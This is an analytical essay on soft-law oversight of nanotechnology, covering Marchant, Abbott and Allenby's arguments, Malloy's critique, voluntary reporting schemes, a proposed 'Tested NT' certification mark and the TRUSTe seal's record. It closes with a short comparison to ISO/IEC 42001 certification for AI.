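# Soft law for nanotechnology and its extension to artificial intelligence: the work of Marchant, Abbott and Allenby

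## The legal argument for voluntary oversight of nanotechnology

Soft law sets expectations for behaviour that governments do not directly enforce. It includes codes of conduct, technical standards, voluntary reporting programmes and certification schemes. From the mid-2000s Gary Marchant and Kenneth Abbott, law professors at Arizona State University, and several colleagues argued that oversight of nanotechnology would have to begin with soft law because ordinary regulation could not yet cope with the technology. Marchant and Braden Allenby, also of Arizona State, later extended the argument to emerging technologies in general, and Marchant applied it to artificial intelligence in 2019.

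Nanotechnology is the manipulation and use of materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Materials engineered at that size, called nanomaterials, can have different properties from the same substance in bulk and are usually more reactive. Their uses include cancer detection, cleaner energy and odour-free socks. The small size and reactivity that make them useful also raise safety concerns, because very small particles may penetrate the body and react with tissue in ways that larger ones do not.

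The nanotechnology papers came first. Abbott, Marchant and their law-school colleague Douglas Sylvester proposed an international agreement in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology* (2006) and looked to earlier technologies for guidance in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* (2009). *A New Soft Law Approach to Nanotechnology Oversight* (2010), by the same three, gives the fullest statement of the legal case and proposes a voluntary certification mark. Abbott and Marchant reviewed eleven voluntary schemes with Elizabeth Corley, a public-policy scholar, in *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (2012). Marchant and Abbott then wrote *International harmonization of nanotechnology governance* (2013), and Marchant was the sole author of *'Soft Law' mechanisms for nanotechnology* (2014), on liability and insurance.

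Allenby's contribution was to the general work on emerging technologies. He edited *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) with Marchant and Joseph Herkert. Its subtitle, *The Pacing Problem*, is the usual name for the tendency of technology to develop faster than governments can make or revise rules for it. He also edited *Innovative governance models for emerging technologies* (2013) with Marchant and Abbott, and published *Soft law* (2017) with Marchant in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

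### What counts as soft law

In a 2014 post for the ASU College of Law blog, Marchant gave a working definition of soft law programmes as those that "set forth substantive expectations but are not directly enforceable by government". Hard law means statutes and regulations that a government can enforce. Marchant, Abbott and Allenby mostly have in mind one kind, command-and-control regulation, in which an agency issues detailed mandatory rules and backs them with penalties.

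Abbott and colleagues treat the difference between hard and soft law as one of degree. They describe a continuum that runs from hard law through soft law to political and social undertakings, and finally to no obligation at all. An example of hard law in nanotechnology is a rule the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 2011, which requires makers of multi-walled carbon nanotubes (microscopic cylinders of carbon) to report any new product or use before marketing it. The Nano Risk Framework, a six-step procedure for evaluating a nanomaterial that the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense released in 2007, is soft law because firms can choose whether to follow it. In 2005, the heads of the same two organisations called for safe and collaborative development in a joint *Wall Street Journal* article. That statement is best classed as a political undertaking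 because it gives nobody a procedure to follow.

Soft law also takes different forms. The EPA's former National Environmental Performance Track offered fewer inspections and quicker permits to firms that committed to better environmental performance. Abbott and colleagues think such a scheme is more "lawlike" than a vague, stand-alone code.

### Five obstacles to regulation

In 2007 a coalition of forty-five non-governmental organisations, led by the International Center for Technology Assessment (ICTA), called for binding rules in *Principles for the Oversight of Nanotechnologies and Nanomaterials*. Marchant and Abbott cite this declaration in both the 2010 and the 2012 papers. The coalition grew out of a strategy summit in Washington that January, according to the Center for Food Safety (2007), one of the hosts. The signatories asked regulators to classify nanomaterials as new substances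 and to keep untested ones off the market. They called voluntary initiatives "wholly inadequate", arguing that firms with risky products have the least reason to join. Marchant and colleagues quote them as demanding a "sui generis" regime, one built specially for nanotechnology, which makes their position look somewhat more sweeping than it was. The full phrase is "modified or sui generis", and the signatories also wanted agencies to use existing law as a stopgap.

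Against this demand the authors set five obstacles.

Nanotechnology had no universally accepted definition, which made it legally difficult for a US agency to regulate. Under the substantial-evidence doctrine, which the authors trace to the Administrative Procedure Act, courts will not uphold a rule unless the agency has adequate evidence for its findings of fact. An agency could hardly assemble evidence that "nanotechnology" is dangerous while people disputed what the word covered. The doctrine is not especially severe. Under *Dickinson v. Zurko*, a 1999 Supreme Court decision the authors cite, the record is adequate if a "reasonable mind might accept" it as such. Still, the doctrine is a real obstacle to a rule covering all nanomaterials, and much less of one to a rule about a single material. EPA's nanotube rule avoided the difficulty by naming the substance.

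Some animal studies had found toxic responses to nanomaterials, a few of them at exposures that may not resemble human ones, while other studies had found little effect. Toxicologists normally estimate the hazard of an untested chemical from structurally similar chemicals, but the hazard of nanomaterials depends largely on size, surface area and surface chemistry, so this method does not work for them. Even single-walled carbon nanotubes vary in coating, size and manufacture, and apparently in risk. US statutes require more certainty than these data provide. To restrict a substance under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA must find an "unreasonable risk"; under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, regulators must find a "significant risk" based on quantitative risk assessment. Marchant and colleagues concluded that the data gaps "paralyze regulatory agencies under most existing statutes".

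That claim is too strong, given their own evidence. They mention that EPA already required an animal inhalation study for some nanotube products whose makers had to notify the agency before manufacture. The agency could order tests even though it knew too little about the risks to set exposure limits.

New applications of nanotechnology appeared every week, and the field was moving from simple particles to sensors, multi-functional drugs and medical devices. Law struggles to keep up with such rapid change, a difficulty known as the pacing problem. This is a stronger objection to rules written product by product than to a general duty to report or test, which would apply to next year's products without amendment. The ICTA coalition argued that the same trend made new law urgent, because existing law was even less fit for the coming devices.

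Marchant and colleagues argue that regulating nanomaterials as a class would be unfair. They take up a comparison by the policy analyst Terry Davies, who suggested that regulating things together because they are small is about as rational as regulating together everything that is blue. If regulators required safety tests for every product containing nanomaterials, a rival product without them might escape testing while posing the same risk or a greater one. Manufacturers would then have a reason to avoid nanomaterials or hide them. The objection holds as long as nobody has shown that nanomaterials are riskier as a class. A supporter of the coalition could answer that the relevant difference is that nanomaterials are less predictable, since a substance's toxicity in bulk form is a poor guide to its toxicity at the nanoscale, and that this justifies extra testing even if it does not justify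 a ban.

Because nanotechnology promised better cancer treatment and cleaner energy, the authors thought that "better safe than sorry" could do more harm than good. This is a reason to be cautious about restrictions, but it does not legally bar them. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument from missing data. In slides on the US government's nanotechnology site, Marchant himself ruled out cost-benefit analysis because there was too much uncertainty to calculate risks or benefits. Large benefits that nobody can yet estimate are not enough to determine how much precaution is justified.

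Marchant and colleagues inferred from the five obstacles that comprehensive command-and-control regulation was not feasible in the near term. They could point out that no government had adopted mandatory rules specific to nanotechnology, apart from a few reporting requirements. The inference has held up reasonably well for the United States and less well elsewhere. Abbott and colleagues acknowledged that by 2012 European regulators had adopted labelling, notification and safety requirements for nanomaterials in cosmetics. In a later survey of the field, Diana Bowman (2018) listed the European Union and New Zealand as the only jurisdictions with nano-specific legislation, while the United States had a reporting rule, guidance documents and a case-by-case approach. Regulators acted product by product, mostly under existing statutes.

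A legal argument can show that a particular rule would probably fail in court, or that an agency lacks the findings a statute requires, but it gives no reason to believe that companies will do voluntarily what the agency cannot compel. Evidence of that can come only from the records of actual programmes.

### Malloy's objection

Timothy Malloy, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had earlier worked at EPA, complained in *Nanotechnology Regulation* (2011) of a "great deal of fuzziness" about what counts as soft law, and argued that its advocates were comparing it with a caricature of regulation. They described regulation as rigid and uniform, consisting of exposure limits that rest on extensive toxicology. Malloy accepted that some regulation fits this description, such as workplace health standards, but much of it can be imposed without knowing the dose at which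 a substance is toxic. Under several Clean Air Act programmes, EPA skips risk assessment and sets emission limits that match the best practices in an industry. The limits vary by type and size of firm, and each plant chooses how to comply. Other rules require companies to hand over information, or to draw up and carry out a plan for managing hazards.

Malloy's alternative was "iterative regulation". Agencies would first require firms to evaluate, select and implement the best available practices for handling nanomaterials, then move to numerical limits as the science improved. He conceded that gaps in knowledge largely ruled out numerical limits for the present. The two sides therefore agreed about the toxicology but disagreed about whether regulators who cannot set a limit can impose other binding requirements. Malloy also worried about delay, noting that tetraethyl lead and the petrol additive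 MTBE became entrenched in commerce while regulators were occupied with research and voluntary initiatives.

Abbott and colleagues largely accepted the criticism that "soft law" is poorly defined. They cited Malloy among the critics, wrote that the term has "no precise technical meaning" and that its definition is "contested", and said they would use it as shorthand. They dealt with the vagueness by placing instruments on a continuum. Malloy (2012), in *Soft Law and Nanotechnology*, agreed that degrees of softness are a better guide than a split between hard and soft law, but wanted to classify instruments by purpose. Some prepare for later hard law, and some influence social norms. Others, such as certification, offer benefits in exchange for compliance, or, like agency guidance, help carry out existing binding rules. This classification is useful because a scheme can serve one of these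 purposes and fail at another.

The authors' answer on regulation is less developed. In his slides, Marchant considered standards based on feasibility or the best available technology, but rejected them because key information was missing and an agency might regulate too much or too little. His only objections to reporting and testing requirements were questions about definitions and legal authority. Those questions were fair, but they concerned drafting, and the later American reporting rule suggests that an agency could resolve them. Malloy has the stronger argument here, because the five obstacles are reasons to avoid a comprehensive regime and numerical limits, but they do not rule out a good deal of ordinary regulation.

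### The graduated pyramid and the advantages of soft law

Marchant and colleagues never proposed to stop at voluntary measures. They adapted a model from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, whose book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) pictures enforcement as a pyramid of increasingly coercive steps. In the original, a regulator climbs when a firm misbehaves. In the graduated regulatory pyramid, as the authors call their version, oversight hardens as data and experience accumulate:

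1. Government and industry gather and share information voluntarily. EPA's Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which invited companies to submit data on their nanomaterials, belongs here.
2. Firms regulate themselves, as the chemical company BASF did with an internal code, or agree on norms with outside groups.
3. Government enforces the industry's self-regulation.
4. Agencies issue traditional mandatory rules in those areas where experience has shown a need for them.

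In 2010 the authors found that nearly everything then in operation was on the lower levels. The third step, enforced self-regulation, is ambiguous. Malloy points out that Ayres and Braithwaite used the term for legally enforceable rules that a firm or an industry had negotiated with the regulator, whereas some writers on nanotechnology seem to use it for voluntary programmes that government and industry run together. In that looser sense, the third step is hardly more binding than the second.

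A more serious weakness of the model is that moving from voluntary measures to stricter regulation depends on data that companies are free to withhold. Malloy thought that businesses generally have strong incentives to shield safety information or avoid producing it, and that many nanotechnology firms were start-ups without the staff to do better. He still saw a political use for the voluntary step, since regulators may have to show that it has failed before they are allowed to impose mandatory rules.

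Abbott and colleagues make four main claims for soft law as an interim measure. One is that it can work across borders. International bodies can seldom bind companies, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development can coordinate test methods, and the International Organization for Standardization had published 23 nanotechnology standards by 2012. The 2006 paper proposed a framework convention, which the 2012 review describes as a hybrid of hard and soft law. By 2017, Marchant and Allenby judged formal treaties too difficult and resource-intensive for most technologies, and looked instead to private standards, guidelines, codes and forums for dialogue.

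Soft law also allows experimentation. A trade association or campaign group can start a scheme without waiting for a legislature, so several approaches can run at once and regulators can learn from the failures, as long as someone collects and shares the results.

Flexibility is the advantage of voluntary oversight with the most examples. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US research institute with no regulatory powers, issued a workplace guide to nanomaterials in 2005 and had published a newer version by 2009. Voluntary schemes can also set terms for particular groups. For example, a consortium of carbon nanomaterial producers negotiated with EPA over a testing programme for its own products. But voluntary instruments may go without updates even when they are easy to revise. The European Commission adopted a code of conduct for nanotechnology research in February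 2008 and planned to update it every two years, but had still not updated it four years later.

The remaining claim is that soft law is fast, and the case for using it as a stopgap depends most on this. Abbott and colleagues say that voluntary measures can fill the gap when formal rulemaking is too slow. They acknowledge that voluntary measures can also be slow, noting that EPA's "modest" stewardship programme "took years to develop". The agency began consulting on it in 2006 and launched it in January 2008, and even then no company had to take part.

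## What programme records, a comparative review and company surveys show

EPA's stewardship programme is the best-documented test of whether companies would volunteer information about nanomaterials. The agency held a public meeting on the idea in June 2005. By that November, a federal advisory committee had suggested judging such a scheme by its participation rate, the amount and quality of the information, the adequacy of firms' existing safety practices, and the lessons for regulators. The programme opened on 28 January 2008 and closed in December 2009.

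### The EPA programme

EPA's programme had two tiers. In the basic tier, the agency gave companies that made, imported, processed or used nanomaterials six months to send in what they already knew about each material's properties, hazards, uses and exposures, and about their own safety measures. In the in-depth tier, companies would pay for new tests on representative materials under a plan worked out with the agency. To promote the programme, EPA staff approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and spoke at over 30 meetings, according to the agency's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009).

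By the six-month deadline, 16 companies and trade associations had reported on 91 materials. The last published count, which Abbott and colleagues give in their 2012 review, was 31 companies and 132 materials in the basic tier and four companies in the in-depth tier. Marchant and colleagues had printed lower figures in 2010, 29 companies and 129 materials, because they were working from an earlier count. (The interim report they cite has the same 29 participants but only 123 materials.)

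To estimate how much was missing, EPA compared the submissions with Nanowerk's catalogue of nanomaterials for sale and the consumer product inventory of the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. It identified about 91 established chemicals that firms were probably selling in nanoscale form. Participants had reported on 28 of these, and the reports indicated commercial production, not just research, for only 15. The gap was wider for individual nanomaterials, because one chemical can come in many sizes and shapes. EPA estimated that about 90 percent of those likely to be on the market had not been reported.

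The estimate is rough because both lists relied on unverified claims from suppliers and included products that fell outside the relevant statute. But both also omitted some materials, including those in products that nobody advertised as nanotechnology. EPA made the comparison when it had reports on 106 materials, but the 26 reported later would not have closed the gap.

Most of the reports EPA received described a material's physical properties, its uses and the firm's safety practices. Very few included the information EPA most needed, which was studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. Many companies claimed confidentiality for part of their data, which limited what EPA could publish. The four companies that volunteered for the in-depth part of the programme all worked with carbon nanotubes or carbon nanoparticles. EPA concluded that "most companies are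 not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

Even so, the agency judged at the halfway point that the programme "can be considered successful". In under a year it had learned a good deal about which materials were in commerce or development, and participants had reported on 12 of the 14 nanomaterials that the OECD had chosen for international testing. Environmental Defense Fund, the campaign group that had written the Nano Risk Framework with DuPont, complained in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009) that the programme had produced limited information on a small fraction of the materials in use or development. The criticism was fair by the advisory committee's standards for participation and data, and EPA itself said both needed more progress.

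None of those standards measures whether the programme made anyone safer. A company's decision to report its data doesn't show whether it ran a careful plant or changed its practices. The participation figures show that voluntary reporting failed to give EPA a full picture of the market, but they don't directly measure workers' exposure or environmental harm.

### The British scheme and the reasons firms stayed out

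The British environment department, Defra, had started a similar scheme in September 2006. Defra (2006) said there was "very little evidence" on the risks of engineered nanomaterials, which made it hard to judge how far existing controls covered them. The response was even smaller than in the United States. The lawyer Lynn Bergeson reported in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (2008) that Defra had received nine submissions by May 2008, seven from industry and two from academia, with no new ones that quarter. The total had reached 11 by the end of the year, and Marchant and colleagues put the final number of participants at 13. They describe all 13 as companies, which is doubtful given the two academic submissions.

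Defra thought poor explanation was part of the problem. Its progress report recommended stating the scheme's objectives and data requirements more clearly, according to the legal news site Technology Law Source (2008). EPA had concluded from foreign schemes that such schemes needed confidentiality, outreach and deadlines. Its own programme had all three and most companies still did not take part, so poor publicity is unlikely to be the main reason.

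A simpler explanation is that firms had little to gain and something to lose. Taking part might earn a company some goodwill from regulators or the public, but reporting risk data could also draw attention from regulators, journalists, campaigners and plaintiffs' lawyers. When the American programme opened, the law firm Hunton & Williams (2008) warned clients that joining might "highlight compliance issues under present law". EPA did use what it learned from the programme to identify several companies that had not filed legally required notices about their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (cage-like carbon molecules).

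Abbott and colleagues add several reasons. Companies did not know how EPA would use their data, especially in the in-depth tier. Some were unsure whether their products counted as nanotechnology, and others did not want the label. EPA had no good list of the firms handling nanomaterials, and the industry was too varied for one or two trade associations to represent it. A Defra adviser, Steve Morgan, blamed companies' reluctance to pay for expensive tests that might not count towards later regulation.

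Many of these explanations came from industry and government speakers at a 2011 conference at Arizona State University, so they are informed opinion, not a survey of the firms that stayed out. The problems they describe also need different remedies, because an agency can fix an unclear definition by rewriting its guidance but cannot remove a company's fear that disclosure will lead to a lawsuit or an inspection that way.

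### Eleven mechanisms compared

Reporting schemes are only one kind of soft law, and a poor response to them might not be much evidence about codes or standards. The 2012 review is broader, covering eleven mechanisms of several kinds. Abbott and colleagues first sort them by who created and runs them, placing each on the governance triangle, a diagram Abbott had devised with the political scientist Duncan Snidal. Its corners represent the state, firms and civil society organisations. The larger a group's role in a mechanism, the closer the mechanism sits to that group's corner.

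The EU research code is near the state corner because the European Commission wrote and administers it. The NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon, an association of carbon nanomaterial producers, is in the firms' corner. The Nano Risk Framework is between firms and civil society. The Responsible NanoCode, a British code of conduct for companies, is in the middle because all three groups had a part in it. Most of the eleven are on the business side of the triangle.

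The authors expected mixed schemes to have an advantage, since companies bring expertise, campaign groups bring independence and governments bring authority. Little evidence supports this so far. The Responsible NanoCode had the right mixture but ran short of money, because its founders refused contributions from companies with commercial interests in nanotechnology and the recession then reduced public and charitable funding. The GoodNanoGuide, an online handbook of workplace practices that also had mixed backing, relied on industry money, and its director acknowledged that this reduced its credibility with some stakeholders.

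The review then asks how far each mechanism had got through five stages of regulation:

1. Agenda setting, which includes gathering information and agreeing on terms.
2. Negotiation of standards.
3. Implementation, meaning help or pressure to put the standards into practice.
4. Monitoring of whether organisations comply.
5. Enforcement, which can mean rewards for compliance as well as penalties.

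All eleven mechanisms had done some agenda setting and several had produced standards, but few did much about implementation. The authors found that none made "any significant provision for monitoring" or offered significant incentives to comply. The table sets out four of the mechanisms as the review describes them.

| Mechanism | Founders | What it contained | Monitoring | Position by 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
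| Nano Risk Framework (2007) | DuPont and Environmental Defense | Six-step procedure for evaluating a material | None of significance | About 10,000 downloads; little public information on its use |
| EU research code (2008) | European Commission | Seven general principles for research | None of significance | Limited awareness; self-assessment tool added later |
| Responsible NanoCode (2008) | Royal Society, the investment firm Insight Investment and two British nanotechnology bodies | Seven principles for companies, to follow or explain why not | No auditable standards | Slowed by lack of money |
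| CENARIOS (2006) | Innovation Society and TÜV SÜD | Risk assessment, tracking of new risks and crisis management | Audits by TÜV SÜD | No public developments since 2008 |

Vague wording made some of these schemes hard to monitor even in principle. Under the EU code, research should be "safe, ethical and contribute to sustainable development", and almost any laboratory could say its work met that description. The Nano Risk Framework was much more precise. DuPont tested it on three nanomaterials and published the results, and the International Organization for Standardization based a 2011 standard on it. But the framework let each company decide what level of safety to aim for, and the download figures show only that people were interested in it.

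CENARIOS, a certification system for risk management, looks like an exception to the finding on monitoring, because a company that wanted its label had to pass an audit by TÜV SÜD, an outside certification body. Abbott and colleagues mention the audits but say it was unclear how the promised "seal of approval" would work, and they found no public sign of activity after TÜV SÜD published the certification standard in 2008. "None" is therefore too strong a description of how the eleven schemes were designed, but it is probably a fair description of what happened in practice.

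Twelve companies founded the carbon producers' consortium in March 2010 in response to EPA's demand for inhalation studies of new nanotube products. By April 2011 they had proposed a joint testing programme that would cover a representative set of materials and cost them less. EPA's in-depth tier had offered firms a similar negotiated testing plan for representative materials, and four had joined. The consortium probably attracted more firms because its members faced expensive compulsory tests if they did nothing, although the difference was modest and the two groups may have had different members.

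The review's critical findings are somewhat more credible because two of its three authors had been arguing for soft law for years. A year later, in *International harmonization of nanotechnology governance through "soft law" approaches* (2013), Marchant and Abbott similarly called the impacts of the international programmes "inconsistent and limited to date". But the review studies the design of programmes, mostly from published documents, so it can show that nobody checks compliance with a code but not how many laboratories changed their practices after reading it. The review recommends that governments and others strengthen soft law and run it alongside regulation. The same findings would also support Malloy's view that agencies should have imposed binding duties sooner.

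### What researchers and managers thought

Simone Arnaldi, of the University of Padua, looked at the question from the companies' side in *Changing me softly* (2017). He studied a laboratory in Veneto, Italy, that tested nanomaterials for toxicity and advised small and medium-sized firms on regulation. Between February and May 2014, he and a colleague interviewed seven people: four of the laboratory's researchers, one researcher from a sister facility, and one representative from each of two companies that worked with the laboratory.

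The interviewees had a low opinion of general codes. One researcher dismissed the EU code as "just blah blah", and a company representative called it irrelevant to firms. They preferred technical standards, checklists and protocols, which specify what a company should do and let it measure the result. They criticised the Nano Risk Framework as vague, although Abbott and colleagues had praised its detail and other critics had found it too onerous for small firms. A procedure that a large chemical company finds practical may be of little use to a small manufacturer that buys in its nanomaterials and knows little about them.

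Cost was another obstacle. Few standard tests existed, so the laboratory had to design a study for each request, and firms often turned it down as too expensive. The researchers considered legal compulsion the crucial incentive for reluctant companies. They thought only a minority cared enough about managing nanomaterials responsibly to act without it, though a good reputation and third-party certification could also help.

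Seven interviews are too few to show how common these views were. Everyone in the sample was connected with one laboratory, which had an interest in selling tests, and one of the two companies sold certification, so the interviewees' enthusiasm for outside certification should be discounted somewhat. Arnaldi notes that he studied opinions about compliance and did not observe compliance itself. Still, the interviewees' complaint about vague principles matches what the 2012 review found in the documents.

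The interviews also bear on company size, the subject of a 2011 article by Jennifer Kuzma and Aliya Kuzhabekova on participation in voluntary nanotechnology programmes. Abbott and colleagues, who cite that article among the more critical assessments of soft law, argue that voluntary schemes tend to favour large firms. A big chemical company usually has environmental staff who already keep safety data and can negotiate with an agency, whereas Malloy noted that many nanotechnology start-ups do not. If so, low participation partly reflects a lack of capacity, and a legal duty to report would not by itself give firms the expertise they lack.

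### The move to mandatory reporting

Diana Bowman re-examined the record of soft law for nanotechnology in a 2020 article for the law journal *Jurimetrics*. The article appeared in a special issue on lessons from earlier technologies for governing AI, according to ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021). By 2020, regulators on both sides of the Atlantic had added binding rules.

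The European Union moved earlier. Arnaldi dates the shift to 2009, when the European Parliament called for chemicals, food, waste and workplace law to address nanotechnology. The EU soon required notification of nanomaterials in cosmetics. In 2011 the European Commission issued a definition of nanomaterials, and new food-labelling rules covered them too. These measures weaken the argument that the lack of an agreed definition hindered regulation, since European legislators agreed on wording for particular groups of products. They do not show that notification gave regulators better safety data than a voluntary scheme would have.

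In the United States, EPA proposed a mandatory reporting rule in 2015, which it presented as a way to fill gaps left by the voluntary stewardship programme (EPA 2015). It issued the final rule in January 2017, seven years after that programme ended. The delay supports Marchant and Abbott's claim that formal rulemaking is slow. But Environmental Defense Fund (2017) blamed opposition "from both industry and other parts of the Federal government at every step", and EPA issued the rule under a section of the Toxic Substances Control Act that was already in force when the stewardship programme began. On this account, the delay had more to do with politics than with a lack of science or legal powers.

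The rule required a single report on each material, covering its chemical identity, production volume, uses, exposures and available health and safety information. Companies that had made or processed a reportable material in the previous three years had one year to comply (*EPA Issues Nanomaterials Reporting Rule*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2017). Those planning a new nanoscale form of a known chemical would normally have to report 135 days before production. Companies had to provide only what they knew or could reasonably find out, without running new tests. In effect, EPA had made the basic tier of the old programme compulsory and left out the in-depth tier, so the rule could do little about the shortage of toxicity studies.

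It is hard to say whether mandatory reporting produced better data. In 2020, after the initial round of reports on existing materials had ended, EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* estimated that there would be 285 respondents a year. EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal of an Existing ICR Collection* (2024) reported only 27 submissions in three years, and the agency cut its estimate to nine respondents a year. Companies may have introduced few new materials, used the rule's exemptions or failed to report. The 27 submissions cannot be compared with the stewardship programme's 132 materials because they exclude the initial round, when reports on existing materials were due.

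An older legal duty provides a better comparison. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify EPA before it manufactures a chemical that is not on the national inventory. EPA received more than fifty such notices for nanomaterials between January 2005 and the end of 2008, and by its count over 200 nanomaterials had been submitted this way by 2020. The stewardship programme collected reports on 132 materials in two years, so the compulsory route was not obviously better at finding out what existed. Its advantage was that EPA could act on the notices. The agency limited uses and environmental releases, required gloves and respirators, and ordered tests where it thought them necessary. The comparison is not controlled, because the duty applied only to chemically new substances and most of the chemicals in the voluntary programme were already on the inventory. Neither set of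 records includes the before-and-after measurements of exposure or illness that would show which approach protected people better.

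## Proposals to give voluntary rules force: certification, liability, insurance and coordination

Marchant and his co-authors thought most companies had stayed out of EPA's stewardship programme because they gained little by joining. They later proposed stronger incentives. A company that followed voluntary rules might get a label that helped it sell its products, a better defence in court or cheaper insurance, and one that broke a public promise might face a government lawsuit.

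### The Tested NT mark

The most detailed proposal is the "Tested NT" mark, which Marchant and colleagues put forward in 2010. A manufacturer could display the mark on a nanotechnology product once it had met requirements set by a federal agency. The company would run its own tests and issue its own certificate, one product at a time. To qualify, it would have to:

1. Give the agency data on the product's characteristics, intended uses and known risks. The reports would resemble those in the basic tier of EPA's programme, except that the company could not keep any of the data confidential.
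2. Carry out at least one screening test for toxicity before sale, chosen from an approved list. In a typical test, animals would inhale, drink or have skin contact with the material, whichever best matched the likely human exposure. Worrying results could lead to further tests.
3. Agree risk management practices for the product with the agency, including monitoring of workers' exposure, and make them public.
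4. Watch for harm after sale, by giving people a way to report injuries and by paying for studies of those exposed to the product.

The agency could order a company to remove the mark and could punish fraud. A certified company could show customers that it had tested its product, and could distance itself from the scandal if a rival's uncertified product proved harmful. The authors left open whether certification should bring legal benefits, such as a cap on liability.

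They chose self-certification for practical reasons, but the third requirement makes it less practical. An agency that had to negotiate a plan for every product would be doing something close to licensing, and would need the staff for it.

The mark would be useless unless consumers trusted it, so the authors considered possible sources of trust. Some people are trusting by temperament, but the authors thought the public viewed nanotechnology companies more like used-car salesmen than like physicians. People also trust familiar settings, which is why a traveller will accept treatment at an unknown American hospital, but that trust does not carry over to a new kind of product. Few nanotechnology firms had a reputation with consumers. Legal penalties can reassure people who distrust a company, but the authors doubted that enforcement alone would make a new mark credible.

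That left what they call associational trust, in which people rely on a third party they already trust. The Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval works this way, since shoppers seldom know why a product received it but trust the organisation behind it. For nanotechnology, they wanted a federal agency to be that third party because Americans trusted government more than industry. They conceded that trust in the agencies regulating technology had declined, and relied on public data and penalties to compensate.

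### The TRUSTe privacy seal

Marchant and colleagues offer their own cautionary example, TRUSTe, a seal that websites displayed to show that they protected users' privacy. Companies certified their own compliance and paid a fee. They write that the seal failed because it appeared on the sites of notorious privacy violators, and they cite a survey that supposedly found sites with the seal 50 percent more likely to violate privacy norms than those without it.

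The figure is not in the source they cite, *Coupons.com and TRUSTe* (2008) by the economist Benjamin Edelman. That article is about a single company, whose coupon-printing software left files with misleading names on users' computers even after they had uninstalled it. TRUSTe kept the software on its approved list for months after Edelman complained.

A separate statistical study, Edelman's (2009) *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found a worse result for TRUSTe. It examined about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose automated systems checked sites for spam, spyware and other hazards. Of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 were untrustworthy, or 5.4 percent, more than twice the 2.5 percent rate among sites without it. The study measured online hazards in general, not violations of privacy norms.

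Edelman derives a simple condition that any useful seal must meet:

P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy)

For a seal to signal trustworthiness, trustworthy sites must be more likely than untrustworthy ones to hold it. His figures imply that about 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones. A consumer who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted the site slightly less if it had the seal.

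The exact ratio is open to dispute. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and a site could send users excessive email without breaking TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe replied that an accreditation programme will err towards rating companies as trustworthy, while SiteAdvisor had sometimes erred the other way. Across TRUSTe's whole membership list, Edelman found a lower failure rate of 3.4 percent in January 2006. But the seal was still negatively associated with good conduct when he controlled for a site's traffic and type.

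TRUSTe's practices help explain this. The companies it certified paid its costs, and Edelman reports that it had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring any member to change its practices. A competing seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. These numbers are too small to show statistically that its members were more trustworthy than other sites. BBBOnLine also built up a backlog, issued only 631 privacy certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

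The Tested NT mark would have copied TRUSTe's self-certification, but its disclosure rules would have attracted different applicants. Marchant and colleagues expected companies with trade secrets or worrying test results to stay away, leaving mostly uncontroversial products. They thought this would help while the mark was new and fragile, because consumers would learn to rely on it if the first certified products proved safe. Consumers might then become suspicious of products without the mark, which would push more companies to apply.

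This could well produce a reliable mark, but it would do less for public safety. The products most in need of testing would be the least likely to carry the mark, and a company with a questionable result could withhold it. The later pressure on other firms would also work only if shoppers could tell which unmarked products contain nanomaterials, and American manufacturers had no general duty to disclose this.

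### Certification in practice

No US agency appears to have adopted the Tested NT mark. Voluntary labels in Europe also did badly, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Technology Assessment (2012). A group of German companies launched the forumnano quality seal in 2008, but by 2012 only two products had received it, and one was no longer on sale. Manufacturers ignored the British Standards Institution's 2007 labelling guidance. Industry worried that consumers would read the word "nano" as a warning.

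Government-backed marks in Asia were more widely adopted. Yao reports in *Taiwan's NanoMark system and related activities introduction* that 55 firms in Taiwan obtained the NanoMark for 2,715 products between 2004 and 2016, more than 2,200 of them construction materials. Registered laboratories checked that a product had nanoscale features and did what the seller claimed, such as killing bacteria on a tile. Some products also went through safety tests, which for antibacterial socks covered skin irritation, toxicity if swallowed, and how much silver came out in the wash.

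Hasmin, Zainol and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure of Nanomaterials under Nanotechnology Product Inventory, Voluntary Certification, and Voluntary Labelling*, compared the Taiwanese mark with schemes in Iran, Russia and Malaysia. They concluded that such schemes promote sales and consumer confidence and do not address health risks. This slightly overstates the case, because their own comparison lists safety checks among the Russian scheme's purposes. They also count only 34 certified products in Taiwan in January 2020, so either the scheme had shrunk drastically or the two sources count products differently. Still, companies evidently will submit to outside testing for a label that advertises genuine nanotechnology, though it is much less certain that they would do so for a label about toxicity.

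The best-known certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. Outside auditors check whether an organisation has a working system for managing AI, including policies, assigned responsibilities and risk assessments. The AI company Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received the certificate. An outside audit avoids the main weakness of self-certification, but it assesses the company's management, not the behaviour of a particular model, and the company need not publish its test results. In this respect the certificate is closer to CENARIOS, TÜV SÜD's risk management label, than to the Tested NT mark.

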